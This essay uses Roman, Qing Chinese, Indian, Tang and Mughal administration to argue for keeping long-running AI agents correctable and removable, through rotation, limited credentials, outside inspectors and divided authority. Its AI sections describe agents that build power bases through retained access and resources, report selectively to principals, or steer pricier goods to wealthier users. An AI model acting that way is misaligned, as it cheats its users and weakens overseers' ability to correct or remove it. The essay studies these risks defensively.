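# Keeping delegated AI agents from building power bases of their own: lessons from imperial administration

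## Officials, AI agents and what a power base is made of

In the spring of 175, Avidius Cassius, the governor of Roman Syria, proclaimed himself emperor after hearing a false report that the emperor, Marcus Aurelius, had died. Avidius already had much of what a ruler needs. He came from Cyrrhus, a town in Syria, and had governed the province for about nine years. About five years before the revolt, he had also received command of the whole Roman East to put down a rising in Egypt. He had seven legions within reach, along with the Egyptian grain that fed the city of Rome. The revolt lasted three months and six days, until two officers killed him. The historian Cassius Dio, a Roman senator of the next generation, reports that Rome then passed a law forbidding anyone to govern their native province.

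Rulers of large premodern states could not run distant provinces themselves, so they gave power to officials and then had to stop them from using it to build up wealth, followers and armed force of their own. Companies and individuals now delegate work to AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses actions such as sending a message or placing an order, and some of these agents run for weeks. Unlike an official, a program has no family, career or life to lose, but the two situations are similar enough to describe in the same terms. The principal is the ruler, company or person who delegates a task and whose interests the work should serve. The delegated agent is the official or AI system that acts for the principal with some discretion. A power base consists of the resources, access, followers or control of information that let an agent resist correction or removal. Entrenchment is the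 process by which correcting or removing the agent becomes steadily harder.

### Why delegation goes wrong

Economists treat delegation as a principal-agent problem. The agent knows things about the job that the principal does not, does much of the work out of sight, and gains from the post in ways the principal did not intend. Avidius himself sent Rome the details of his campaign against Parthia in 165 and received a seat in the Senate as a reward.

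*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), which applies the economic framework to AI, distinguishes several kinds of unequal knowledge. Moral hazard, or hidden action, arises when the principal cannot observe whether the agent serves her faithfully, so the agent is tempted to act against her. Adverse selection, or hidden information, arises when the principal cannot fully judge the agent's abilities or character before the appointment. If both sides had the same information, the principal could in theory write a contract that made good service the agent's best choice, even where their goals differed. Diverging goals therefore cause trouble only when there is also something the principal cannot see. This was a practical comfort for a ruler, because he could do little about an official's ambition but more about what he himself saw and what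 the official held.

The theory in its simplest form describes a single bargain, but in a long delegation the agent can change. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an AI agent does not stay as it was at the moment of delegation, and the same was true of governors. The man who took over Syria in 166 was born locally and had a good war record. By the time he rebelled in 175, he also had nine years in office and an eastern command. The same paper cites a finding from economics that monitoring and bonding reduce the loss from delegation but do not eliminate it. Bonding means that the agent puts up something it will forfeit if it misbehaves. An AI agent has no estate or relatives to put up, so those who delegate to it have to rely more on monitoring it and limiting what it can accumulate.

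### Four parts of a power base

The most obvious part of a power base is resources, such as money, troops, land and computing power. Avidius had legions and grain. An AI agent with a budget can hire people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, describes a marketplace named RentAHuman, where an agent with an account can post a job, accept an applicant and release the payment. In one count of 303 jobs on the site, 99 came through channels built for software. That count covers one platform at one point in time, so it doesn't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

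Access is the ability to enter places and systems and act there with authority. The eastern command gave Avidius lawful power in provinces well beyond Syria. An AI agent gets access to a system through credentials (passwords, keys and tokens), which may keep working after the task that required them has ended.

Avidius's relationships gave him support that no emperor had granted. He was a native of the region, and his daughter had married into one of the best-known families of Lycia, in southern Asia Minor. Users can also become attached to an AI agent. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) presents software, built with MIT, for agents that keep generating thoughts even when nobody is talking to them. Its developers found these agents "highly engaging" for teams because they behave more like a person. This is the developers' impression of their own product, but it is plausible, and a team that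 enjoys working with an agent will probably object when someone takes it away.

When an agent controls information, the principal has to judge it by what it chooses to pass on. The capital knew a governor through the dispatches he wrote. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes the same problem with AI agents, where an agent that has finished its task may report back selectively to advance its own objective at the expense of the principal's.

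Each of these parts can help build the others. Avidius's command brought him troops, and his standing in the East brought him provinces that the troops alone might not have held. An agent that loses one part can sometimes rebuild it from the rest. This is a reason not to overstate what the law that followed his revolt achieved, since it restricted relationships but did not limit long terms or sweeping commands.

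### The four controls

Rotation moved an official to another post or replaced him after a limited time, before he had developed deep relationships and private knowledge of the place. The rule of avoidance barred him from serving where he had family, property or old ties, so he did not start with ready-made relationships. Qing China combined this rule with short terms. The Spanish empire relied on independent inspectors, who weakened an official's control of information because they worked outside his chain of command and reported to the ruler. In Mamluk Egypt, the principle was that posts could not be inherited. An office's powers and income returned to the ruler when the holder left or died, so the resources and access did not pass to his heirs.

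None of the four does much to reduce the resources and access of an agent who is still in post. Rulers could do that by dividing the post's powers between officials. Cassius Dio writes in *Roman History, 59.20.7* that the emperor Caligula feared a revolt by Lucius Piso, who had been chosen by lot to govern Africa and was to have a large army there. Caligula split the province and gave the troops to a different official, an arrangement that still stood in Dio's time, nearly two centuries later. Software engineers do something similar when they give each program only the permissions its job requires.

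### Long-running AI agents at the end of 2026

A long-running AI agent is an AI system that works toward goals over days or months and keeps memory, access or both between tasks. Most such agents are idle nearly all the time. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for software developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that wakes when an event arrives, such as a message or a scheduled task, does a stretch of work, saves a record of what happened and goes idle again. Five components surround the model: an inbox that collects events, timers, memory, permissions, and an outbox for the agent's work. Stored data and standing permissions make it the same agent from one week to the next. A governor carried his memories and friendships with him, but much of an AI agent's equivalent is in files that its principal can open.

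Anthropic attributes the recent spread of these agents to better judgment in the models and to lower prices, which have fallen fastest for long tasks. Switching from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the price of typical work by 40%, but on one benchmark of long coding jobs it cut the price of each solved task by 78%.

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent collects quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. The agent works briefly between long waits, during which a supplier may raise the price, ask a question or stop replying.

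In 2026 dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic spent 11 days turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved that state into a shared graph of theorem statements, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. Because the plan was stored outside any single agent, replacing one should be easy, and in this case the arrangement also improved the work. Mathematics is a favorable setting, though, because a proof checker examines every step, which leaves very little opportunity for hidden action. No comparable check exists for an agent's dealings with suppliers.

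Zhu and Cai distinguish several things that can persist after a task ends, and they object to talk of "long-term agents" that treats persistence as one capability. A principal who wants to replace an agent has to deal with each of these things differently. The table applies five of them to an imagined stock-ordering agent like the one in Prakash's example.

| What persists | Example in a stock-ordering agent | What replacing the agent involves |
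|---|---|---|
| Task state | Orders still awaiting approval or delivery | Handing the list to the successor |
| Memory | Notes on which suppliers deliver late | Reading the notes, then keeping, correcting or erasing them |
| Skills | A saved script for comparing quotes | Testing the script before another agent runs it |
| Changes to the world | Orders placed and prices agreed | Honoring or undoing each commitment |
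| Authority to act | A login to the purchasing system, with a spending limit | Revoking the login |

The row on memory concerns persistent memory, the notes or records that an AI agent keeps and uses in later sessions. Zhu and Cai hold that lasting permission carries a different kind of risk from lasting memory. An agent that can repeatedly modify live systems may run into changed policies, expired assumptions or people the original task did not affect, so its authority needs conditions for renewal, a means of revocation, a budget limit and audit records. They also found that, as of August 2026, the public evidence was much stronger for agents finishing bounded jobs than for agents managing obligations over weeks or months. The Fermat project was large, but it was a bounded job. Claims about how agents behave after months of service still rest largely on extrapolation.

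### Entrenchment without a plan

Avidius rebelled because of false news. Whether or not he had considered rebelling before then, he already had the means, and his own superiors had given him many of them through successive appointments. A power base can form without ambition, which matters for AI agents because people disagree about whether such systems have intentions at all.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) offers a way to describe a disloyal agent without settling that dispute. It deals with personal AI agents that recommend things to buy, and it assumes neither intentions nor even a utility function, a numerical ranking of the outcomes an agent prefers. It treats the agent as a box that takes in context and puts out prices. The agent works against its user when

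$$\bar{p}_{\text{rich}} > \bar{p}_{\text{poor}}.$$

Here $\bar{p}_{\text{rich}}$ is the average price of what the agent recommends to well-off users, and $\bar{p}_{\text{poor}}$ is the same average for users with little money. In words, the agent recommends more expensive things to people it has reason to think are rich, although they never asked it to find the most they would pay. When a user has explicitly told the agent not to do this, it cannot be defended on the grounds that rich people often prefer more expensive things and a good assistant would notice. An inspector can apply the definition from outside by changing one fact about the user and checking whether the recommended prices change.

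*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports a small experiment on entrenchment, as distinct from disloyalty. The experiment simulated bodies moving in a virtual Petri dish, each run by a controller far too simple to reason. No controller received a goal, a reward or a score. Each had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food, and when a controller's time ran out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over its body. In the first environment, the population settled on a constant backward push that happened to hold the body just inside the feeding zone. Nobody had designed this behaviour, and a hand-built controller that used the available sensors did better. In a second environment, where the push no longer sufficed, controllers came to use a local food signal, and the share of time spent near food rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%.

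Behavior that kept itself in place had spread for that reason alone. This is only distant evidence about working AI agents, and Shkolnikov did not test the mechanism on language models. The nearest counterpart might be a company that renews whichever agents, notes and permissions are hardest to remove. After enough renewals, its agents would be hard to remove even though no person or program had intended that.

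### The test for a control

If entrenchment needs no motive, a control has to be judged by whether it makes the agent easier to correct or remove, and by how much it reduces performance.

In Cassius Dio's *Roman History, 52.23*, an adviser to the emperor Augustus recommends that governors serve at least three years and at most five. He argues that officials who leave sooner have barely learned their duties and never use what they learned, while many years in office make them conceited and encourage them to rebel. By this standard, Avidius had stayed in Syria about four years too long. The adviser also opposes sending a governor straight from one province to the next, because the harm comes from the total time in power. He wants the governor to go home between posts and live as an ordinary citizen.

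The loss of local knowledge had consequences that a governor's subjects could see. Cassius Dio's *Roman History, 54.5* gives two reasons why the Cantabri, a people of northern Spain, revolted against Rome under Augustus. They were following their neighbors' example, and they despised their governor, Gaius Furnius, because he had only just arrived and they supposed he knew nothing of conditions among them. They had misjudged him and he defeated them, but they might not have revolted against a governor who had already spent a few years in the province.

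## Qing China: short terms and a ban on serving at home

Like Gaius Furnius, a county magistrate under China's Qing dynasty (1644–1911) was normally new to the place he governed, and the people there knew it. The court moved magistrates every few years and kept them out of their home provinces. There were more than 1,600 counties, with an average of about 100,000 people, and the magistrate was the senior official in each. *Merit-based Recruitment and Government Performance* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) lists his duties as collecting the land tax against a fixed target, keeping the granaries, organizing relief after floods and droughts, running the police and sitting as the judge. A man who did all that among his own relatives would have had much of a power base on his first day.

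### A county drawn by lot

In 1800 a forty-year-old named Ma Qipeng entered the monthly lottery held outside Tiananmen Gate in Beijing to assign government posts. He drew Juye, a county along the Grand Canal in the eastern province of Shandong. Koss, in *Political Geography of Empire* (2017), found a record of the draw in the files of the Board of Personnel, the ministry in charge of appointments. Ma came from Shaanxi, far to the west. He had no degree and had never held office, but he had bought his eligibility and paid extra to shorten the wait.

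He could not have gone to a county in Shaanxi, his native province. *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* (2025) describes a rule of avoidance that barred centrally appointed officials from serving in their native provinces. Rome adopted much the same ban after Avidius's revolt. But such a ban deals only with ties of birth, and an official might still try to get himself sent to a province where he has a friend or a brother-in-law. Assigning counties by lot prevents him from arranging this and prevents his superiors from selling him the post.

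Liu and Zhang describe how the lottery worked. Each month the Board counted the vacancies left by death, illness, promotion and dismissal. It then took the same number of men from the queue of waiting officials, in a fixed order that depended on how they had qualified, and drew lots to match them to the counties.

The lottery took no account of whether a man suited the place. Liu and Zhang use this as a natural experiment on 493 counties between 1736 and 1795. Some magistrates had passed the higher civil service examinations. Others had bought office, had been recommended by a high official or were the sons of one. When a disaster struck, counties whose magistrates had no examination degree received relief about 5.5% of the time. Counties under examination graduates received it 1.54 percentage points more often, an increase of more than a quarter. Ma belonged to the weaker group, the magistrates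 without a degree, though Koss thinks his later promotions suggest that he turned out well.

The lottery formally covered 1,066 of 1,440 ordinary counties but filled far fewer posts. Koss counted the men on the monthly lists and found that they made up at most 33% of new magistrates in 1750, 22% in 1800 and 18% in 1850. Of the 107 magistrates serving in Shandong in 1800, only 21% had come through the central lottery, while 27% had transferred into important counties and 52% had arrived by other routes. One common route, which opened in 1752, assigned men by lot only to a province. They did odd jobs in the provincial capital until the governor proposed them for a county.

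So the governor came to make a choice once left to chance, though the written rules changed much less. Liu and Zhang checked their data for favoritism and found that, on average, examination graduates and other magistrates went to counties with similar populations, tax targets and distances from the provincial capital. This supports their comparison between the two groups, but it is weaker evidence that each man was assigned by lot, because a governor could have favored his own clients in both groups without changing those averages.

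### The emperor's grades

The Yongzheng emperor, who came to the throne in 1722, thought the lottery too risky for the counties that mattered most. He could not abolish it, because men who had passed the highest examination regarded a post as their right. In 1723 he exempted certain counties on waterways, and later some along the coast, and let provincial governors choose the magistrates there. He still needed a way to decide which other counties to exempt.

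In 1728 Jin Hong, a newly appointed official in Guangxi, in the far south, proposed giving each county up to four labels. He could send the emperor sealed letters that only the emperor was allowed to open. The Board of Personnel put the scheme into effect in 1732.

| Label | Translation | What earned a county the label |
|---|---|---|
| Chong | Thoroughfare | A position on a busy highway |
| Fan | Troublesome | A large amount of complex official business |
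| Pi | Wearisome | Frequent tax arrears |
| Nan | Difficult | Violent customs, frequent theft and a "wicked" population |

The number of labels largely decided who chose the magistrate. In a county with three or four, the governor picked him, usually by moving a man already serving elsewhere in the province, and asked Beijing to approve. The Board normally chose for counties with two or fewer. Juye had lost a label in 1769, which left it with *pi* and *nan*, so it was in the lottery when Ma drew it. That same year, the governor asked for the right to choose its magistrate again. Koss suspects he did so because an untried man without a degree had arrived.

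The grades did affect which magistrates were sent to which counties. In Shandong in 1800, 20% of the magistrates in four-label counties were novices, compared with 32% in three-label counties and well over 60% in counties with no labels. Important counties also had more staff. By the end of the dynasty, about 60% of the four-label counties in the empire had an assistant magistrate, compared with only 5% of those with no labels.

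Governors could not fill important posts as they liked, either. In 1800 the magistrate of Yutai, a three-label county in Shandong, was impeached after the three-yearly inspection found irregularities. The governor proposed the magistrate of nearby Jinxiang as a replacement, but the Board rejected him for lack of experience. Two senior provincial officials then reviewed the other candidates, ruled out those with disciplinary problems and those already in important posts, and found that nobody met every requirement. They proposed an assistant magistrate with more than five years in that job, and he got the post. A patron in the province was not enough to secure a county like this, because the Board competed with governors for control over appointments and had its own reasons to object.

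The weak point was that Beijing had to rely on provincial reports to know whether a county had become harder to govern. A governor who exaggerated a county's difficulty enough to get it three labels gained the right to choose its magistrate. Koss points out that governors also had a reason to be truthful, because they would answer for it if an incompetent magistrate let the Grand Canal fail. This risk restrained some governors but did not restrain Guo Tai.

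Guo Tai took a senior post in Shandong in 1771 and later became its governor. He sold magistracies and sought higher grades for the counties whose posts would sell for the most. Pu County went from no labels to three. A magistrate named Chen Juecheng wanted to move there and gave 1,000 taels of silver to a prefect (the official in charge of a group of counties), who used the money to buy a jade plaque for the governor. Guo Tai recommended Chen to the throne, and Chen then paid him another 1,000 taels in cash.

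The Board noticed that too many counties were being upgraded. When Guo Tai asked to upgrade Gaotang, the Board brought in the emperor, and from then on Guo Tai could upgrade a county only if he downgraded another. He complied by upgrading rich counties along the canal and downgrading poorer ones on the coast. The limit stopped the inflation of grades but not the fraud. Many of the counties newly graded as important were close together, which Koss suggests let him run the fraud through one or two loyal prefects.

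He received a death sentence in 1782. Koss links fifteen changes of grade to his years in Shandong, and many of them stayed in force until the dynasty fell. Neglect did damage even where no one was corrupt. In the nineteenth century the canal counties kept their high grades while the canal decayed, and the coastal county of Jiaozhou dropped to routine status just as Western powers were pushing into the area. The lottery had ignored merit but given officials nothing to sell. Using grades brought merit into appointments, but the grades depended on reports from people with an interest in the result.

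### Years in office

Magistrates had no formal term, but they were evaluated every three years and needed about three years in a post before they could move to an important one. According to the standard account, the Board listed 23 men a month for the lottery that filled 944 counties. At that rate, each man would have had to stay about three and a half years.

Koss finds that the real average was shorter, because illness, punishment and the duty to leave office to mourn a parent ended terms early. Liu and Zhang's records contain 9,984 appointments in 622 counties over sixty years, or one per county every 3.7 years. Gaps in the records would make this figure too high, so the two sources roughly agree.

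Careers varied widely around this average. According to a biography on the Chinese Text Project, an online library, Wang Huizu became magistrate of Ningyuan in the southern province of Hunan in 1786. He moved to a neighboring county in 1788 and to another Hunan post in 1790, then lost his office in 1791 after what he described as an intrigue against him. He held three posts in about five years, which left him little time to learn who had influence in each place.

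Wang Daoheng had the opposite kind of career. By 1800 he was seventy and had served in Shandong for 43 years, with only minor interruptions, in about a dozen counties. The governor then suggested him for the quiet county of Gaoyuan, even though the Board controlled that post. He retired on sick leave in 1809. Each move had separated him from the people of one county but kept him in the province. Koss calls this type of magistrate the governor's man and an expert on local problems. The avoidance rule kept Wang out of his native province but did not stop Shandong from becoming a second home. He seems to have used his knowledge well, and his superiors called him "mature, experienced and working earnestly", but his career depended more on people in the provincial capital than on the court.

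During a magistrate's term, his superiors judged him mainly by results they could count from a distance. A shortfall in the land tax blocked his promotion and brought penalties that grew with the size of the gap. He had deadlines for serious criminal cases and faced punishment if the Ministry of Justice overturned his verdict. The clearest rule on disasters concerned locusts. Campbell and Gao report in *The Impact of Crises on the Careers of County Magistrates* that an infestation was in itself evidence of negligence. Since the magistrate was also the person who had to report disasters, the rule gave him a reason not to report infestations.

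Transfers are hard to interpret even with the officials' files. Koss's *Imperial Governance Techniques* reproduces the records of two officials over fifty who moved from important counties to middling ones. The court may have moved them because they had done badly or taken bribes, or as a favor to two aging men.

### The people who stayed

When Ma reached Juye, he needed others to tell him which families owed tax, which witnesses lied and what had been tried before. A man from Shaanxi could probably make himself understood in Shandong, since people in both provinces spoke forms of northern Chinese. A northerner posted to Guangdong or Fujian often needed an interpreter in his own courtroom.

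Three groups could help a magistrate. The first was the subordinate officials, such as assistant magistrates and school directors. A county had at least 3.4 of them on average. Like magistrates, they came from elsewhere and moved between counties, but Koss found that they stayed longer and could brief a newcomer on local politics. The second group was the office's clerks, who handled the paperwork, and its runners, who ran its errands and made arrests. Clerks and runners did not rotate at all. The third group, the gentry, was outside the office and consisted of local families with examination degrees and the privileges that came with them.

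At the average rate of turnover, a clerk who worked for twenty years would have served five or six magistrates. He knew the files and who had paid whom, and if a magistrate tried to reform the office, he could expect to outlast him within a few years. The gentry could wait even longer. Modern historians usually hold that magistrates, who were too few and poorly trained for the work, handed much of their authority to underlings they could not control. Much of the testimony comes from officials, who had good reason to blame their clerks, so it probably overstates the clerks' dishonesty, but honest clerks would have had the same advantage in knowledge.

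Some minor officials were in a similarly strong position. *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* describes local functionaries whom the avoidance rule did not cover. They outnumbered magistrates, often stayed in office longer, and knew the local dialect and balance of power well.

The dynasty kept its own appointee from building a power base, but control of information passed to people it neither appointed nor transferred. The grading system probably made this worse in the less important counties, which received most of the novices and the fewest subordinate officials, so their magistrates needed clerks and gentry most. Juye lost its subdistrict magistrate at about the time it lost its label, while nearby Heze, which had three labels, gained a subdistrict magistrate.

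Magistrates partly remedied this by hiring private secretaries. Before he held office himself, Wang Huizu spent 34 years as a legal secretary to sixteen officials, about two years each. The editors' introduction to *A Private Secretary's Itinerant Life*, a translation of his autobiography, says the work attracted men who kept failing the examinations because it paid better than teaching. Such a secretary could check a clerk's draft against the law, and he owed his job to the magistrate, but he might know the county no better than his employer did.

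Some evidence also suggests that a capable magistrate could control his staff. Liu and Zhang found fewer records of misconduct among officials serving under examination graduates than among those serving under other magistrates. They attribute this to better supervision, but the graduates may also have reported less misconduct. The figures cover ranked officials, not clerks.

### A test in modern India

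The Qing evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the avoidance rule, because no comparable group of magistrates served at home. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian Administrative Service, the elite corps that runs India's districts and government departments. Each recruit joins the service of one state, normally for life, and only some are placed in their home state.

Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2020), in *Organization of the State*, asked 831 civil servants, politicians, editors, business leaders and other senior people to rate officers they knew of. The survey produced 84,379 ratings of 1,472 officers on a scale from 1 to 5. In a plain comparison, officers serving in their home state were rated as effective as those serving elsewhere. That comparison is misleading because recruits with higher examination ranks had a better chance of getting their home state. If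 they were already more able, their ability could have hidden any harm from serving there.

The researchers got around this with a quirk of the allocation rule. About a third of vacancies were for "insiders", and nearly every recruit asked to go home. Recruits competed for these places within brackets made up of people from the same state, the same caste category and the same year. A recruit who was alone in the bracket was almost sure to go home if a suitable vacancy existed. One who shared the bracket might not, and whether anyone else from that bracket passed the examination in the same year was largely a matter of luck. Being alone raised the chance of a home posting by about 23 percentage points, from a base at which 28% of all officers went home. The effect of the posting itself is then

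$$\text{effect of serving at home} = \frac{\text{difference in rating between sole and competing candidates}}{\text{difference in their chance of a home posting}}.$$

Sole candidates scored 0.101 points lower on effectiveness. The 23-percentage-point difference in the chance of a home posting counts each officer once, but the ratings cover only some of those officers and count an officer once for every rating. Among the ratings, the paper's results imply a difference of about 36 percentage points. Dividing the gap in effectiveness by this difference gives an effect of −0.284 points, or 0.27 standard deviations, which is about half the gap in ratings between officers under suspension and everyone else. Home officers also scored lower on honesty and on concern for the poor. Their largest drop, 0.479 points, was in the ability to withstand improper political pressure, as a ruler who feared local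 capture would have predicted.

Some respondents may rate more harshly than others. When Xu and colleagues compared only officers rated by the same person, about three quarters of the gap on their combined index remained.

The evidence on suspensions is weaker than the paper's summary implies. In 2012, only about 21 of 1,847 officers were under suspension. Sole candidates were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be among them, a difference that was barely significant by the loosest conventional standard. Yearly records from 1980 to 2019 show no average difference. A gap appeared only as corruption rose, with each standard deviation of extra corruption in a state raising the yearly suspension rate of sole candidates by 0.4 percentage points relative to other officers. The overall rate was 0.8%.

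The ratings also varied with corruption. In a state with average corruption, sole candidates scored 0.107 standard deviations lower on the combined index, and each further standard deviation of corruption widened the gap by 0.147. On these figures, the penalty disappears in a state about 0.7 standard deviations cleaner than average. The effect was worst in Bihar, Rajasthan and Karnataka, and zero or positive in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Kerala. In the more corrupt states, home officers also did worse when more colleagues from their intake year were serving at home.

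These officers' median posting lasted 14 months, shorter than most Qing terms, yet serving at home still made a difference. The gap did not close as outsiders gained experience, and in the more corrupt states it was widest among the most senior officers. Frequent moves within a state evidently do not break ties to that state, so rotation is a poor substitute for avoidance. The finding supports the reasoning behind the Qing rule, but it comes from a democracy with a free press and home states of tens of millions of people, and it does not measure what the rule achieved.

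### When local ties help

Bhavnani and Lee (2017), in *Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance*, studied the same service and found that districts gained more high schools when more of their officers were local. They used the share of each district's villages that had a high school in 1991 and 2001, and the share of its officers who came from the state. To separate cause from effect, they relied on officers' first postings, which state governments often assigned by alphabetical order or serial number. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of local officers (27 percentage points) raised the share of villages with a high school by 0.6 points, or 4.6%, which is about eight more schools in a typical district over a decade. It had no such effect on the number of telephones, which district officers did not control.

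The benefit of local officers was undetectable where fewer than about 20% of people could read in 1971, or where few people bought newspapers. Bhavnani and Lee argue that readers learn what an officer has done, voters complain to politicians, and politicians can transfer him to a worse post. If they are right, local ties helped where the officer was easy to move. Their test is indirect, since literate districts differ from others in many ways, but there was no sign in survey data that educated people or newspaper readers cared more about schooling in particular.

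Their results also bear on the problem of dialect. The advantage of local officers did not shrink once the researchers accounted for how many officers spoke the state's language, as it should have if language explained the advantage. The test is weak outside northern India, because hardly anyone there but local officers spoke the state's language. Still, the result suggests that an interpreter would not have given a Qing magistrate everything that a local man had.

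The two Indian studies conflict less than they appear to. Bhavnani and Lee studied district officers, most of them early in their careers, and looked at schools, which anyone can see. Xu and colleagues covered whole careers, including senior jobs in state capitals, where favors are easier to hide. Both found that local officers did better where outsiders could hold them to account. Where outsiders could not, Bhavnani and Lee found no effect, while Xu and colleagues found harm.

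In China after 1980, local ties helped public services even without elections. In *Elite Capture in the Absence of Democracy*, Persson and Zhuravskaya (2010) studied the Communist Party secretaries who ran 30 provinces between 1980 and 2005. They counted a secretary as local if he had risen from low to high office within the province, even if he came from elsewhere. Provinces under local secretaries spent a larger share of their budgets on services such as education and health, had more primary school teachers and relied less on irregular charges on businesses. These provinces also spent a smaller share on investment and government consumption, and they built less.

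Persson and Zhuravskaya explain this by saying that a local secretary owed his career to the officials and factory managers who had backed him, and rewarded them partly with services that ordinary people could also use. The researchers call this capture by a local elite. It benefited the public because the elite's wishes happened to be closer to the public's than the secretary's own were. Where the elite wants land or tax exemptions instead, the same obligations would lead to worse government.

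These secretaries were also agents of the central leadership, which appointed them and wanted growth above all. Better schools helped the province, but a secretary with obligations to local backers was serving someone other than his principal. Good local services are not enough to reassure a ruler whose main worry is whether he can still remove an official. The Communist Party still rotates its provincial leaders, and Bhavnani and Lee cite a figure of only 18% serving in their home provinces.

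## Terms too long and too short: Tang commanders, Mughal revenue holders and a New England governor

A Qing magistrate usually left his county after three or four years. The Tang dynasty, which ruled China from 618 to 907, similarly limited senior army officers to four years in one place. The court stopped enforcing the limit, and the general An Lushan kept two commands on the northeastern frontier for more than a decade. In December 755 he turned his armies against the emperor. The war lasted until 763, and the dynasty never fully regained control of its provinces.

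An's career is a strong argument for short terms. But an official who knows he will soon leave has little reason to look after a place and some reason to take what he can from it. Critics of the Mughal empire accused its revenue holders of behaving this way, and two economists have worked out when officials should be expected to do so, using a governor of New England as their example.

### The army that stayed on the frontier

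Early Tang generals commanded their armies only for the length of a campaign. Graff's *The Reach of the Military* describes regiments of part-time soldiers who farmed at home, drilled in winter and took turns guarding the capital. For a campaign, the court placed some of them under a general from one of the guard commands in the capital. When the fighting ended, the soldiers went back to their farms and the general to the capital.

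This worked while wars were short. By the late seventh century, the Tibetans and the Eastern Türks had become too strong for a single expedition to defeat, and the armies sent against them settled into camps that gradually became permanent garrisons. In the following decades the garrisons merged into ten frontier commands. In 742 each of the five largest had between 55,000 and 91,000 soldiers.

At first the court rotated the men, usually after two or three years. Rotation was expensive because replacements had to be moved across the empire, and it sent soldiers home just as they had become experienced. In 737 the court began recruiting volunteers for long service instead, offering them extra pay, permanent tax exemption, and land and houses for families who came with them. By early 738 the quotas were nearly full, and the court let the remaining conscripts go home. The change saved money,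 produced better soldiers and spared many farmers from conscription. But the soldiers now lived where they served, so a general who stayed as long as they did could become the only commander they knew.

An Lushan stayed in command for more than a decade. According to a biography on the Chinese Text Project, he was an officer in the Pinglu army, in the northeast, when a deputy chief censor came to survey the region in 741. An courted the censor and bribed the censor's servants. The censor praised him at court, and the emperor Xuanzong promoted him. In 742 he became military governor of Pinglu, a post that let him maintain troops, collect taxes and appoint subordinates. He later added two adjoining commands. The court routinely approved his choice of officers, and it did not object when he replaced 32 Chinese commanders with non-Chinese favorites early in 755.

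The historian Edwin Pulleyblank argued that the revolt grew out of Xuanzong's decision in 747 to put non-Chinese generals in charge of the frontier, where the army had become foreign to the civilians behind it. Skaff's *Barbarians at the Gates?* uses tomb excavations and epitaphs to show that Chinese and non-Chinese soldiers served on both sides of the war. If the loyal and rebel armies had much the same mixture, the soldiers' origins cannot explain why one rebelled. Skaff blames the court, which allowed one man to hold several commands, ignored the four-year term limit and let the censors' oversight of the frontier decay.

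Because these failures occurred together, we cannot tell from An's case how much harm the long term did by itself. Avidius Cassius, the Roman governor of Syria, also served for a long time and held too large a command. The length of a term probably matters most when a commander controls appointments, since each extra year lets him replace more of the officers who might refuse to follow him.

Encyclopaedia Iranica's *An Lu-shan* describes how a quarrel at court led to the revolt, as An and the chief minister each tried to undermine the other until An resorted to force. He captured Luoyang, proclaimed a new dynasty in 756 and then took Chang'an, the capital. By then he was ill and nearly blind, and early in 757 his son had him murdered.

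His death did not end the war, because his armies and their officers remained. To win it, the court gave loyal commanders their own provinces to draw men and money from, and it left some rebel generals in charge of theirs in return for peace. The original ten commands grew to more than forty military provinces, most of them in the interior. The dozens of new provinces were smaller than his command had been, but the court could not control them either.

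### The Song reaction

Provincial militarism ended only after the Song dynasty took power in 960. Its founder was a general whose troops had put him on the throne, so he had good reason to stop other generals from taking power the same way.

The Song placed generals under civilian officials. Zheng (2015), in *Military Moral Hazard and the Fate of Empires*, adds that one branch of the bureaucracy administered the soldiers while another decided where to send them. A general who wanted to march on the capital would therefore have needed help from outside the army. The court also regularly moved garrison units without their generals, so that commanders and soldiers remained strangers. Even generals who won battles could come under civilian suspicion, and civilian ministers blocked the career of Di Qing, one of the ablest.

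Historians often partly blame these arrangements for the Song's poor military record against its northern neighbors, to whom it lost north China in 1127. A general who first meets his soldiers shortly before a battle does not know which units he can rely on, and a divided chain of command is slow to respond. The neighbors were also formidable, so it is hard to say how many of the defeats the controls caused.

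Zheng's economic model explains why a ruler might accept some military weakness. A more powerful army is more likely to win a foreign war, but also more likely to win a revolt. Soldiers stay loyal only if their share of the empire's surplus is at least as large as their chance of taking all of it by force. An army with a 30% chance of overthrowing the government must receive at least 30% of the surplus. The government gets this money from farmers, who work less when they keep less. An empire with rich and aggressive neighbors should accept the expense of a strong army, partly because the army can recover some of it in plunder. An empire with poor neighbors should keep its generals weak.

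The model assumes that a weaker army defends less well, so it is not evidence that the Song's defenses suffered. It does help explain why the Tang court needed strong frontier generals. Using records of battles and city populations, Zheng found that pressure from neighbors was unusually high under the Tang and the short-lived Sui dynasty before it. About 32% of emperors in that period owed their throne to the army, compared with 20% over the whole of imperial Chinese history and 62% in the Roman empire. The Tang court could have given its frontier generals large armies and still limited their terms to four years.

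### Mughal revenue rights

The Mughal emperors of India also wanted commanders who could fight, and they dealt with the risk by separating these commanders from land. *The Mughal Empire* (Richards, 1993) describes the system that Akbar built in the late sixteenth century. In 1595 his service included 1,823 men with a numbered rank, who together had to supply at least 141,053 horsemen. The ranked men's pay and allowances took 81 million of the 99 million rupees that the empire spent or saved each year.

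Many of them received this pay as a jagir, the right to collect the taxes assessed on a stated area, which might be a few fields or several subdistricts. A jagir gave its holder no ownership of the land, no authority to govern it and no right to live there, and most holders sent agents to collect the money. Akbar's jagirs were closer to a salary than similar grants under earlier dynasties, which had included authority to govern the district and had sometimes stayed in one family for generations.

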